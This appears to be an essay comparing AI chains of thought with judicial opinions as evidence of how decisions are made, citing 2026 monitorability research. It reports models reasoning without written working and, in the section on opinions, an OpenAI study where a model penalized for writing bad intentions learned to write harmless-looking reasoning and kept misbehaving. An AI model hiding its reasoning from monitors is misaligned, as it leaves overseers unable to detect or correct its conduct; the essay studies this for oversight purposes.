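AI models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. One test measures the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any working, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes.

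OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without a chain of thought partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It measures how well a model predicts text by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average penalty in bits per token. A model that needs 2 bits per token has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after this stage were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes to the models' internal design also helped.

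draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers of computation several times over. If so, it can take more steps before each word than an ordinary model of its size, and so needs to write fewer of them down.

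As a model trained on court records improves at prediction, it gets better at finding faint links between a defendant's circumstances and the outcome, but it probably also gets better at using those links without writing anything about them.

GPT-6 Astra may still depend on its written reasoning for many problems it could have solved without it. The 40-minute figure shows only that readers can no longer assume the model needed to write out its reasoning.

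### Opinions compared with chains of thought

Judicial opinions and chains of thought both read like accounts of how a decision was reached, but in experiments each has left out a factor that changed the decision. This weakens both as evidence of how decisions are made.

Penalizing or criticizing what a model or a judge writes can also make the writing less informative. Liu and colleagues describe earlier OpenAI research in which developers penalized a model during training for writing down bad intentions. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. A judge learns from reversals and criticism which reasons she can't put in an opinion, and she can likewise change how she decides or only what she writes.

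The main difference between a chain of thought and an appeals court's opinion is when each is written. A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and reads it while producing the answer, so the reasoning can be a cause of that answer. An appeals court usually votes first, and the opinion can then affect the result only if its author can't justify the result in writing, or if a colleague reads the draft and switches sides. This is a good reason to expect more from a chain of thought than from an opinion. But reasoning that comes first may still have no effect on the answer, as a low Necessity score would show. Models can also write their reasons afterward. When a developer tells a model to answer and then justify, or a judge in Shenzhen gives one the decision and asks for the reasons, the text follows the decision, as an opinion usually does, so there is the same reason to expect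 less from it.

A chain of thought and its answer also come from the same model, whereas a judicial opinion may have been drafted by a clerk who had no vote, then changed to keep another judge's vote. If the opinion omits a reason that moved the judges, that may be because the clerk never knew it. When a model leaves a hint out of its chain of thought, the hint was in its prompt as it wrote.

Models are much easier to test than judges. A judge who had just decided Vuković's case would recognize it when it came back with Horvat's name, so Spamann and Klöhn could compare only small groups of judges, and only a large gap would have been significant. A model keeps no memory between runs unless someone gives it a record, so it can decide both versions many times. With 1,000 runs of each version, a gap of about 4 percentage points would be significant. It would show how one model decides one case,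 whereas the judges' results were an average over people who may have differed. A tester who wants to know how the model treats sympathetic defendants in general still has to write many different appeals, because repeated runs cover only one case.

Researchers can also stop a model's reasoning after the third sentence, change a word and let it continue, or delete all of it and see what the model decides without it. They can't do any of this to a judge's reasoning. The closest anyone has come with people is to change when judges write their reasons, as Liu did in China, but that can't remove a thought a judge has already had.

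Schauer argued that a reason published in a judicial opinion commits the court in later cases, even if it had no effect on the first decision. A chain of thought doesn't commit a model in this way, because the next run starts without it. The same model may decide an identical case on a different ground unless someone puts the earlier reasoning in the prompt or trains a model on it.
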